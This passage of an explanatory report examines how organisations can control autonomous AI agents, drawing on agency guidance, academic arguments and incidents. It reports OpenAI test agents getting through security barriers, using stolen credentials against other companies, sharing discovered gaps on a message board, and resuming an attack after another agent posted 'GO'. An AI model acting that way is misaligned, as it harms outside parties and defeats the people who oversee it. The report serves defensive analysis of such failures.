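| IR-4, incident handling | Intruders and malicious software | Harmful actions by the company's own agent |

The last row would have mattered at OpenAI because its responders learned on 27 June that a test run was causing the suspicious traffic, and an internal cause is usually a reason to relax.

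National cyber agencies take a similar approach. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. It told them to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage with ordinary code that doesn't depend on the model. For example, an agent should not have access to powerful tools while it reads e-mail from strangers.

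In May 2026, agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. It advises organisations to bring agents under their existing security programmes, start with low-risk tasks and avoid giving agents broad access. It also advises them to expect unexpected behaviour and to put the ability to reverse actions ahead of efficiency.

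Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the country's media and technology regulator released in January 2026, is voluntary and covers people's duties in more detail. It recommends that organisations assess and limit the risks before deployment, make named people accountable, apply technical controls throughout an agent's life, and give users the information and training they need. The technical controls, which include limits on tools, testing, gradual release and monitoring, are familiar, but the advice on approval is newer. Organisations should define when an agent needs a person's consent, such as before an irreversible action, and check regularly that this oversight works, because people come to trust a system that has usually been right.

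The main additions in all these texts concern the agent's instructions, the text it retrieves and the attention of the people who supervise it. The texts offer little evidence of how well the adapted controls work, because few organisations have published measurements. Security practitioners list much the same controls. Meghan Hollis of the research company Gartner told IT Brew that companies had been building sandboxes from firewalls and separate networks "for decades". Ben Beath of the consultancy Avanade has a rule that no agent goes live without a named person to contact if it breaks, and says that when he asks who that person is, he often gets no real answer.

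### Whether existing controls are enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for controlling AI with established methods. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades. They expect people to keep control of AI through methods such as auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers and least privilege. They also expect companies to want this control for commercial reasons, because a badly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth using. They argue that defences should not depend mainly on the model behaving well.

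The Replit and Amazon cases fit this view closely. Separate databases and peer review are decades old, and both companies adopted them soon after the damage. The commercial incentive also worked, but only after a customer had publicly lost his data.

The OpenAI case supports both sides. OpenAI concludes that least privilege, separation and strong authentication remain as vital as ever, and two of the failures, a shared credential and an alert that nobody acted on, were ordinary ones. But the agents also got through barriers that OpenAI had tested, by finding flaws that the barriers' makers had missed. The safeguard that OpenAI most regrets not using, monitoring the agents' written reasoning, has no close counterpart in classical automation, because a payment program doesn't write down what it is considering.

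Alan Chan and colleagues argue for new shared systems in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). They compare these to HTTPS, the protocol that lets a browser check a website's identity and encrypts the connection. No single online shop could have created HTTPS by itself. They propose ways to link an agent to a responsible person, dedicated channels for agent traffic, and ways to report incidents and undo harmful actions across organisations.

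A common channel for reporting incidents might have helped Hugging Face and OpenAI identify the source of an attack sooner. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but did not know whose. OpenAI got in touch the next day without realising that its own agents were responsible. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked about them.

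An identity scheme would have helped less, because the agents were using other people's credentials and nothing would have made them present their own. Such a scheme stops an agent only if the website refuses every visitor without valid identification, which is impractical for a site open to the public. Replit and Amazon did not need shared infrastructure, since each could fix its problem alone.

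Others doubt that any external limit will last, because agents are getting better at finding gaps. Scientific American places AISI's report in a series of recent incidents that point to a control problem. A rough calculation shows why agents that share discoveries are especially hard to contain. Suppose an environment has two barriers, and each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a gap in either one.

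- If the runs are isolated, one run has to find both gaps itself. The chance is one in a million per run, or about 0.1% over 1,000 runs.
- If a run that finds the first gap leaves a note, later runs can start from there. The group then needs only two successes in 1,000 tries, and the chance of that is about 26%.

Sharing makes the same two barriers roughly 260 times less reliable. The example assumes that nobody repairs the first gap in the meantime and that the barriers are otherwise independent, so the exact figures mean little. But it suggests that OpenAI's message board did as much damage as any single flaw, and that keeping agents from communicating is itself a control. It also suggests why a barrier that has held against human attackers for years may fail against thousands of automated attempts.

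A company can reduce the number of attempts that the calculation counts. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the trouble came from agents that had used an unusually large amount of reasoning on these unsolved tasks. A limit on effort, like the run-time limit on a scheduled job, would probably have ended many of these runs before the agents turned to other companies' computers.

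CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the incident a failure of alignment (the model's own tendency to do what people intend) as much as of security. The company found that its test model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT. This is encouraging for ordinary use, but Lemkin also relied on instructions, and OpenAI's figure doesn't show how well they would hold up over days of work alongside other agents.

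In its messages, one agent noted that it should not harm real systems outside its task, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents left the board because they judged the activity wrong. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them, and to stop when a task proves impossible. This training would not replace barriers, but if it works, fewer agents will look for gaps in them.
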